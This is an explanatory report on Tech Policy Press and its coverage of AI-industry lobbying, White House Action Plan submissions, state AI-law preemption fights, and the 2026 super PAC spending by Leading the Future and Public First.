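# Tech Policy Press on AI industry lobbying and political spending

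## Tech Policy Press and the ways AI companies influence US policy

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. It publishes news, analysis, opinion and a podcast. It regularly covers how AI companies and their investors try to shape US government policy, including what they ask of the White House, what they spend on lobbying, and which candidates their money helps. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, founded it with Bryan Jones, who now chairs the board. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press*, a page about the foundation's grants, gives the founding year as 2020. The publication's legal entity is Protego Press, which was the name of an earlier version of the project. Impala's *Protego Press*, a profile on a site about nonprofits, dates the entity to 2019.

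Tech Policy Press says on its *About Us* page that it aims to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and it lists the concentration of power first among its concerns. It is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, so donors can deduct their gifts and the organization may not campaign for or against candidates.

The founders' own money and small donations paid for the early work, and foundations have paid for most of the work since. The Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation gave grants in 2022, Reset.tech in 2023, and the MacArthur and Ford foundations in 2024. MacArthur's 2024 grant was for $300,000. In 2026 it gave another $600,000 over three years for general operations as the publication "continues to grow its work on artificial intelligence." These are large sums for a small organization, since Protego Press spent about $512,000 in all of 2023, according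 to Intellispect's *Protego Press*, which draws on the organization's tax filings.

Tech Policy Press sells no business sponsorships and says it names every donor above $5,000 in its public filings. No AI developer appears among the funders on its website. However, DuckDuckGo, which made charitable donations in 2024 and 2025, is a search company that competes with Google, a frequent subject of the coverage. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a 2024 funder, manages giving accounts for wealthy donors, many of them from the tech industry, so readers can't tell from its name alone whose money funded a grant. The publication says donors have no say in editorial decisions.

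### Who writes, and whose view it is

Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, hosts its podcast, and writes its Sunday newsletter as well as his own articles. He previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at The Economist, mostly on the business side, and he also teaches at New York University and Cornell Tech, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Justin Hendrix*. Solana Larsen, formerly of Mozilla and Global Voices, joined as managing editor in August 2026, as Hendrix (2026) announced in *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*.

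Cristiano Lima-Strong did much of the straight reporting on Congress and AI. He had written The Washington Post's tech policy newsletter and, before that, covered tech policy for Politico. *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press* (Roush, 2025) reported his hiring as associate editor in February 2025, and by November his byline listed him as senior editor. The current staff list does not include him.

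Tech Policy Press labels each article, and a reader who ignores the labels will attribute claims to the publication that it never made. "News" means reporting by staff or by fellows, writers whom Tech Policy Press supports for a year to cover a region or a subject. In a typical example, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*, Lima-Strong (2025) attributes the objections to named senators and consumer groups and the case for the bill to its supporters, while he mainly explains the procedure and the vote count. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, a more recent example by UK fellow Breese (2026), covers British ministers' arguments over how far AI rules should go.

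"Analysis" and "Perspective" are harder to tell apart at a glance. In its *Contributor Guidelines*, Tech Policy Press defines analysis as evidence-based explanation of a policy debate, and perspective as commentary with "a clear opinion" on what should happen. Staff write both. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) is an analysis. Hendrix compared five national polls and reported that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but warned that each pollster had worded the question differently.

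Unpaid outside contributors write many of the perspectives. They must disclose relevant affiliations and funding, and they speak for themselves. Many are advocates. Claypool (2026), in *Don't Trust Trump?*, argued that big tech companies had bought favor with the president, and estimated that together they had spent at least $653 million backing Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024 and 2026. The figure may well be sound, but it comes from Rick Claypool's own report for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group where he is a research director. Eryk Salvaggio, another contributor on this subject, writes critically about OpenAI's policy papers.

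Podcast episodes need the same care, because the host and the guests make separate claims. In the July 2025 episode *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, Hendrix interviewed three critics of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's new AI strategy. One of them, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, called it "very much reflective of the interests of the tech industry." She was a participant in the dispute, since her institute had just helped organize a rival plan with more than 100 other groups. No defender of the administration's plan took part.

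Tech Policy Press's remaining formats are closer to reference material: transcripts of hearings and interviews, roundups of policy news, and trackers that follow policy over time. A transcript of a Senate hearing is often more useful to a researcher than any article about it, because it records in full what an executive told lawmakers.

The publication's rule is that all opinions belong to their authors, including those in Hendrix's columns. But the editors choose what to publish, and they receive far more submissions than they can use. Readers can therefore infer something about the editors' interests from a run of perspectives critical of AI companies, though it doesn't mean the editors agree with any one author's argument.

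### Hendrix on corporate power

Hendrix (2025) stated his concern most fully in *Call for Contributions*, where he invited other writers to examine the political influence of tech billionaires, whom he described as having "inexhaustible resources" and seeming increasingly beyond accountability. He asked how democracies can protect the public interest when these people can "bypass, reshape, or capture traditional institutional constraints", and he listed lobbying, campaign finance, legal threats and control of communication platforms among their methods. In asking this, he took for granted that their power exists and is dangerous.

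Two months later, Hendrix (2025) applied the idea to OpenAI in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, criticizing the company's offer to build AI infrastructure for other countries in partnership with the US government. He doubted that an American company could export democratic AI while democracy at home was faltering, and wrote that the administration's policies "appear nearly perfectly congruent with the goals of industry." His main evidence was that officials had just withdrawn Biden-era limits on the spread of advanced chips and AI models after companies objected to them.

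That sequence is consistent with corporate influence, but the same article could also support a different reading. Hendrix also reported that senators of both parties wanted other countries to buy American AI, and that the Democrat Maria Cantwell went further than her Republican colleague Ted Cruz by proposing a "tech NATO". Politicians who already want US technology to dominate will agree with US technology companies whether or not anyone lobbies them. The word "congruent" describes such agreement without implying that lobbying caused it.

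Hendrix's language has since become blunter. He introduced a podcast episode, *Casey Michel on Breaking the Tech Oligarchy's Grip* (2026), by saying that the rise of the tech oligarchy "threatens democracy in the United States and abroad." Michel, an author who studies corruption, then endorsed the phrase "legalized bribery" as a description of American campaign finance. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, Hendrix titled his newsletter *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* In all of these pieces, Hendrix worries about who gets to decide, even when the executives are calling for restraint.

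### Three routes that leave a public record

AI companies try to influence US policy in several ways, three of which leave public records: written comments to federal agencies, registered lobbying, and election spending. These records vary greatly in how much they reveal.

A request for information is a federal agency's public call for written comments before it makes policy. Companies, advocacy groups and private citizens can reply. The White House science office opened one for the AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments. No other route gives readers a company's requests in full and in its own words. *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), by researchers at the Internet Governance Project, could therefore examine OpenAI's submission phrase by phrase. It concluded that the company used "alignment with democratic values" to mean "using our product."

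It is much harder to establish whether a comment had any effect. Agencies have to respond to significant comments in formal rulemaking, but not to comments on a request for information, so officials can follow one submission and ignore thousands without explaining why. Companies also write their comments knowing that journalists and rivals will read them. Salvaggio complained in *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called in Congress for risk controls similar to those in a California bill, SB 1047, yet the company opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it. Published proposals are better evidence of what a company wants people to think it supports than of what it will fight for.

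Lobbying means direct contact with officials on a client's or employer's behalf, and federal law requires those who do it regularly to register. In quarterly reports called lobbying disclosures, companies and lobbying firms state what they spent or earned lobbying the US federal government, on which issues, who their lobbyists were, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Axios used such filings in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) to report that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Its issues included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met with members of both chambers and with officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the same quarter, or about $66,000 a day, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech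 Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*, so eight days of its lobbying spending would cover Tech Policy Press' entire 2023 budget.

A disclosure doesn't have to identify the official a lobbyist met, the date, or what the lobbyist asked for. A company can list a bill without stating whether it wants the bill passed or defeated. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can dine with a senator or call the president without being named in a disclosure. State lobbying, such as the SB 1047 campaign, falls under each state's own rules.

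Totals for "AI lobbying" also call for some caution. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. But a filing gives one sum for the quarter, with no breakdown by issue, and those three companies also lobby on many other issues. Any figure for AI alone therefore depends on how an analyst treats filings that list AI with other issues. Adding lobbying firms' earnings to companies' spending would count some fees twice, because a company's total already includes what it pays to outside firms.

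Election spending influences policy indirectly, by helping to decide who gets elected. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In practice, it buys advertisements for or against a candidate. Super PACs grew out of two court rulings in 2010, including the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United*. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports. From these reports, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted $43.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races by mid-July 2026, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

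The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven Texas candidates for Congress, under names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. A journalist can trace those names to tech money in filings with the commission, but someone who sees the advertisement on television probably won't. The filings also lag behind events, and groups announce their own totals in the meantime. Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC network, reported raising $50.1 million in 2025 and then announced a total of more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Money that arrived after December, or that donors had only promised, would not be in the 2025 filings, so the larger figure isn't necessarily exaggerated.

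A dark money group is a nonprofit that can spend on politics without naming its donors. It is usually a 501(c)(4), the tax category for "social welfare" organizations, which may take part in elections as long as that isn't their main purpose. These groups file a public yearly tax return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Free Press Action Fund* shows that one 501(c)(4) advocacy group had revenue of $471,000 and spent $767,000 in 2024. The public version of the form omits donors' names, and a group that spends money on the November 2026 elections can wait until well into 2027 to file. A dark money group can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the group as its donor, so the original donors usually remain unknown.

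Claypool's article mentions some money that fits none of these three routes, such as Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and tech companies' pledges toward a new White House ballroom.

The industry's central demand in the 2026 elections is a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws, The Next Web (2026) reported. Congress would do this through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Preemption matters because states have passed hundreds of AI-related laws while Congress has passed very little, so a federal statute that blocked the state laws could leave companies with few AI-specific rules to follow. One such proposal was a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025.

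## What AI companies asked for in White House submissions and lobbying

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the AI Action Plan should include, with responses due by March 15. AI companies, think tanks, trade groups and news publishers replied, according to Just Security. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft published their submissions around the deadline. Meta had not done so two days later, according to Meyer (2025) in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. The government released every comment in a searchable database on April 24, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, so early press coverage relied heavily on the submissions that companies had chosen to publish. The administration published the plan on July 23.

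### Where the companies agreed and differed

The most widely shared request was for federal preemption of what TechTarget called a "growing patchwork of state AI laws". Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted the plan to include it. OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, wanted the federal government to regulate how developers build models and the states to punish harmful uses. Anthropic's published recommendations did not include preemption.

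The companies were similarly split on copyright. Developers train models on large amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted, and argue that this is allowed under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Google and OpenAI both asked the government to support that reading, and Google's request angered people in the entertainment industry, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI called its version "the freedom to learn". Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted legal protection for training. Anthropic's recommendations left copyright out, although music publishers and authors had already sued the company over its training data.

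The companies wanted different things on export controls. OpenAI favored stricter controls on China and looser ones for democratic countries. Google asked for "balanced" controls, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Anthropic wanted tighter controls and singled out the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US limits, according to a newsletter from the consultancy FGS Global (2025). Meta and Andreessen Horowitz cared most about open models, which anyone can download, and opposed limits on releasing them.

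Anthropic also went furthest on safety testing. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that evaluated advanced models, and to build up its own capacity to test models for national security risks. OpenAI preferred a voluntary arrangement. Google wanted "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations", in a filing quoted by Axios. Andreessen Horowitz presented its whole submission as a defense of "Little Tech", its name for startups. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) described startups as a driving force of American innovation in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*.

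Most of these positions fit the business of the company that took them. Meta gave its models away, so limits on open models would have hurt it more than OpenAI. That doesn't make the arguments wrong. But it is misleading to speak of "the AI industry's position" on anything except state law and copyright, and Anthropic differed from the others even on those.

### What became of the request for preemption

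Tech Policy Press published at least four pieces on the plan in the ten days after its release. It had also covered at least one of the submissions, from the software trade association SIIA, according to SIIA (2025). The day after the release, the news piece *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) described the 28-page document as a sharp departure from the Biden administration's greater focus on safety. Hendrix's critical podcast episode came out the same day. A later opinion piece, *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025), warned that the plan might undermine state laws. Branch, Beller and Slocum all worked for Public Citizen, the advocacy group that also employs Claypool.

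*July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) is the most useful of the four for tracing a request. Two of the three writers worked at a consulting firm for foundations and nonprofits, and the third was then the publication's managing editor. They counted over 90 federal actions in the plan and highlighted two that concern state law. The administration urged agencies to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" about AI programs. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to assess whether state AI rules could interfere with the commission's authority.

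The plan threatened to withhold money from states, which is less than OpenAI and Google had asked for. Overriding state law generally takes a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized, so a White House strategy can't do it. The plan doesn't bind even federal agencies. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that do bind them, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out, but those dealt with "woke" AI, permits for data centers, and exports.

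An analysis from Georgetown Law links the plan's stance on state rules to OpenAI's submission and to wider industry lobbying. The link is plausible, but the similarity is weak evidence that the lobbying shaped the plan. The White House had asked for ways to support US dominance in AI without excessive regulation, which invited companies to request less regulation. Trump had also revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January, before the comment period opened. Several companies and business groups asked for preemption, so even if the comments did persuade someone, nobody can tell which comment was responsible.

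The plan's language about funding could also have come from Congress. House Republicans had passed a moratorium on state AI laws in May, and a later version would have applied only to states that sought federal broadband grants. The plan's language looks more like that version than like OpenAI's proposal. The administration left out OpenAI's most distinctive idea, relief from state rules in exchange for sharing models, which would have been a better sign of the company's influence because few others were asking for it.

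The companies also failed to get some of what they wanted. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* said the administration seemed ready to give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nearly everything they had requested, except copyright exemptions. That is a large exception, since four of the five companies compared here had asked for help on copyright, though Trump did take their side in his speech that day, saying that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article they used. "Nearly everything" also overstates what Anthropic got. A week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licenses to resume selling the H20 in China. Anthropic still said it was "encouraged" by the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing, in a statement that Lau and colleagues quoted beside warmer praise from xAI, Palantir and IBM.

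### The fight over state AI laws

The moratorium went to the Senate as part of a major budget bill. It began as a ten-year ban, and its supporters later shortened it to five years. They argued that it would spur innovation and help the US keep pace with China. Opponents included Republican governors and consumer groups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ten-year version "far too blunt" in a newspaper essay. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium from the bill.

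Despite the lopsided vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said his party would keep pushing for the proposal and floated a two-year version, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, House leaders considered adding the moratorium to the annual defense bill, Lima-Strong reported for Tech Policy Press. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Lima-Strong wrote that the plan might still fail because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats were already promising to block the provision. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "a poison pill". Congressional leaders left the moratorium out of the final bill.

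Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The July plan had already included both the funding threat and the role for the commission.

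An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold grants, but it can't repeal a state law. The order seems to have fallen short of what the industry wanted, since it went into the 2026 elections still demanding a single national framework from Congress. By October 2026, lawmakers had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which cites a count by the American Action Forum.

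### Which California bills survived

If Congress won't preempt state laws, companies have to lobby the states one at a time. In October 2025, Tech Policy Press published *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025), a rundown of that state's legislative session. It often names the groups on each side of a bill, which federal lobbying disclosures don't do. These groups are easier to identify in California because its legislative committees list supporters and opponents in their published analyses.

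The clearest case in the article is SB 57, a bill meant to protect electricity customers from higher rates caused by data centers. The Data Center Coalition and other tech groups lobbied hard against it, arguing that it was redundant and would slow construction. Governor Gavin Newsom eventually signed a version that only ordered a study, due by January 2027. SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, also became law in a weaker form. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, withdrew its support and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots without strong safeguards away from minors. Tech lobbies paid for a social media campaign against AB 1064, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

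Other outcomes are harder to credit to lobbying. Newsom vetoed AB 93, which would have made data centers disclose their water use. The industry had warned about trade secrets, while the governor said he didn't want to impose requirements "without understanding the full impact on businesses and consumers". He may have agreed with the industry for his own reasons, or given a reason that sounded better than his real one. Tech and advertising groups opposed AB 566, which makes web browsers offer a single setting to refuse the sale of personal data, but he signed it. Companies also don't always lobby against regulation. Google and Meta supported the approach in AB 1043, a law that requires app stores to ask users' ages.

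CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit California news site, described a similar pattern. The governor signed only one of six bills on algorithmic pricing, after a year of what it called aggressive lobbying, "sometimes behind the scenes". It also listed the browser setting as an outright win for advocates of regulation.

SB 53, the year's best-known AI law, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports and protects whistleblowers. Mithani calls it a more limited version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The industry's campaign against SB 1047 may therefore have delayed and weakened the law, though California still became the first state to pass a law of this kind.

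### How much the companies spend

Most of the federal spending totals come from watchdog groups and other news outlets. In the first quarter of 2025, OpenAI spent $560,000 on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $360,000. A year later, OpenAI spent $1 million and Anthropic $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Anthropic $1.97 million, Quartz (2026) reported. Over those fifteen months, OpenAI's quarterly spending roughly doubled and Anthropic's grew more than fivefold, despite a small dip at the end of 2025.

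Meta spends far more, but its spending has not climbed in the same way. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that it spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, and just under $6 million in the second. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put the third-quarter figure at $5.9 million, the most of any big tech company. These sums also cover Meta's lobbying on privacy, children's safety and trade.

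Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 is less clear. POGO, a government watchdog, reported that the two companies and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures above for OpenAI and Anthropic, plus the $1.25 million for Nvidia in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), total only $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to the companies' own totals, or Nvidia may have amended a filing. Whatever the reason, the $7.5 million belongs to a different series from the earlier figures. It supports the claim that spending rose, but it can't be compared with those figures to calculate how fast.

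### Why the totals differ

Many of the totals that journalists quote come from Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against money in politics. The group of companies it includes in these totals keeps changing. Minkin (2025) counted $50 million from seven companies over the first nine months of 2025, or about $17 million a quarter. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million for one quarter, from eleven companies and their trade associations. Some of that increase may come from the larger group.

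The daily rates are even easier to misread. Minkin reported nearly $400,000 for each day that Congress was in session. Issue One reported $226,000 a day for the second quarter of 2026, apparently counting every calendar day. Minkin's total comes to about $183,000 per calendar day, so the daily rate rose, although a reader comparing the two headlines would think it had almost halved.

Even one company's lobbying total for a single year can vary by source. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.62 million in 2025 by Issue One's count, which Raw Story reported, but $13.10 million according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Subsidiaries could explain some of the gap, because large companies file under several names. Bloomberg Government had to combine three Google entities to get its figure.

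Bloomberg Government instead measures the income that lobbying firms report from clients for AI-related work. Its total of almost $130 million for 2025 excludes the reports that companies file for themselves, according to the method note to *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This produces some odd rankings, such as the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers outspending Anthropic, which has its own lobbyists. The analysts identified relevant filings using keywords that include "big data", "autonomous vehicles" and "smart glasses", and they counted the full fee even when a filing also covered other subjects.

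"AI lobbying" in this sense also includes lobbying by the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to defend copyright against AI developers. Its chief executive told Bloomberg Government that the administration's thinking had gone through "a grand evolution" in the association's favor between May and December. Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted the opposite outcome on copyright, paid outside lobbyists about as much as the association did, more than triple what it had paid in 2024.

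Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing up fees but has other problems. Issue One found that six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first. Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied on AI in 2023 because it included anyone who reported AI as an issue for any client, so a lobbyist who raised AI once for a hospital counts the same as one who works only on AI.

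None of these methods can show which position the lobbying money supported. Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but Anthropic and a supporter of the moratorium could list the same provision and ask senators for opposite votes. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The totals can't support that claim, and POGO's article adds that some companies favor more oversight.

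Some spending never appears in a filing. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners advises the defense AI company TurbineOne on its AI messaging. Bloomberg Government reported that the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it doesn't have to disclose what it charges.

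## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network, to influence elections. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to back industry-friendly candidates from both parties in national and state races and to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

Tech Policy Press reported on the network in its monthly policy roundups, which it labels as analysis. *August 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) did not mention the network's launch and focused mainly on government AI contracts and the dangers chatbots pose to children. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) opened with election money. It described a surge of industry spending aimed at state AI laws, named the largest donors, and reported that Leading the Future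 had picked its first target, New York legislator Alex Bores.

Their evidence was mostly the groups' own announcements, such as how much they had raised or pledged. They quoted Leading the Future once and gave more space to its critics, including Bores, two other state legislators and Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that compared the fight over Meta's political spending to David and Goliath. When Hendrix (2026) turned to the campaign the following August in *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections*, his subject was chatbots and election disinformation. Most of the detail about the money comes from election filings and from reporters at other outlets who read them.

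### Donors, affiliates and the crypto model

The November roundup's heading, "Leading AI companies launch super-PACs", blurs who paid, because most of Leading the Future's known donors are investors. According to Axios, the donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the AI startup Perplexity. OpenAI says it has "not made donations to any super PACs". The Pixel Envy blog post *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* called this technically true but not meaningfully so, since Brockman co-founded the company and its chief global affairs officer encouraged the network's creation. A filing can show that the money was Brockman's, but not whether he gave it with OpenAI in mind.

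Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its affiliates Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A third affiliate, Build American AI, is a dark money group that does issue advocacy. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million ad campaign for a single federal AI law that would preempt state laws.

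Leading the Future took this design from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. The Nation reported that Fairshake spent more than $133 million through party-specific committees in the 2024 elections. CNBC reported $200 million, in an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Nation counted only independent expenditures, meaning campaign spending not coordinated with candidates, so CNBC's figure may include other kinds of spending.

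Leading the Future also shares some people with Fairshake. Molly White, whose newsletter Citation Needed tracks tech money in politics, notes that Josh Vlasto, a longtime Fairshake adviser and spokesman, now heads Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who encouraged Leading the Future, helped set up Fairshake.

*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a post by danieleth, explains the strategy. The group spends money to help politicians who side with the industry and hurt those who don't, using whatever message works in that district, so it doesn't depend on changing what voters think about crypto or AI. Other politicians then notice and adjust their positions. CNBC credited Fairshake's spending with a major crypto bill.

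### The argument for one national standard

Like the industry, Leading the Future demands a single national framework. At its launch it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or keep the benefits of AI from reaching people. It called New York's bill a "clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow the country down. Vlasto and the network's other leader, Zac Moffat, told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to hold back AI and that they would be the "counterforce", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

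This argument relies heavily on China. Vlasto said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that someone will have to protect children, privacy and jobs as AI spreads, and asked, "who in the world would you rather have controlling that process?" He offered the United States and China as the two choices. But a New York legislator who wants AI companies to publish safety plans isn't choosing China, and knowing which country leads doesn't tell us what its companies should have to do.

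The complaint about a patchwork is stronger, because a company that serves the whole country must follow every state's law, and the cost rises as the laws multiply and diverge. But "one national standard" could impose strict rules, weak rules or almost none. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year while preempting state laws on model development for three years, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported for Tech Policy Press in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A candidate who supported that bill would be supporting both regulation and preemption.

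In May 2026, Leading the Future backed three Democrats in Congress, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Either the network opposes state AI laws much more than it opposes regulation in general, or it wanted allies among Democrats who were likely to be reelected anyway.

The network also had more friction with the Trump administration than its policies would suggest. Fortune reported that the network's positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. But Lau and colleagues reported in November that the White House called the launch a "slap in the face", given what Trump had already done for the industry.

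### Public First, Anthropic and Meta

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, organized the main opposition, now known as Public First. It backs candidates who favor AI safeguards and set out to raise $50 million. The November roundup quoted its promise to defend the public "against those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation".

Three months later, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network. The Nation describes the nonprofit as a dark money group, and the donation is public knowledge because Anthropic announced it. Public First also copied its rival's structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

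By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That was nearly three times what Public First was aiming to raise. In June, two Democratic organizers launched a smaller opponent of Leading the Future, the Guardrails Alliance, which had raised at least $5 million by the end of the month.

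Meta kept its money separate from both sides and concentrated on state politics. Its American Technology Excellence Project pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates around the country, and a second committee covers California. The Nation (2026) listed two more, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state races in Texas. Spending on state races is sensible for a company worried about state laws, since state legislators write them and a state race costs much less than a seat in Congress. It also makes the money harder to track, because committees that work only on state races generally report to state agencies, and totals taken from federal filings can miss them.

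State-level money from the industry and its rivals has gone mostly to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The version that reached the governor in 2025 would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models". He was also running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a part of Manhattan so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future announced a multimillion-dollar campaign against him in November 2025, seven months before the primary.

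Bores seemed to enjoy the attention. He said the industry saw him as the "biggest threat" it would face in Congress, and told Semafor that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

The network had objected to Bores's bill, but its ads attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company whose technology Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses in deportations, according to Common Dreams. That association is damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company that the ad was highly deceptive, because the company had been much less involved with the agency when Bores worked there. Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's main donors, co-founded Palantir, so the network presumably didn't run the ads because it disliked the company.

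The Arizona Capitol Times put the cost of the campaign against Bores at $8 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, counted spending on both sides. According to the summary of its findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores in a single House primary. If the $8 million and $21.3 million figures are both right, Public First spent about $13 million on Bores, more than Leading the Future did, though the $8 million may be an early or partial count.

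One individual backer also spent nearly $2 million to support him, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and the Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000. The June roundup in Tech Policy Press mentioned only the alliance's spending, and presented the alliance as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Millions of dollars in AI-related spending supported him, but someone who read only the roundup would picture a rich industry crushing a critic with hardly any money behind him.

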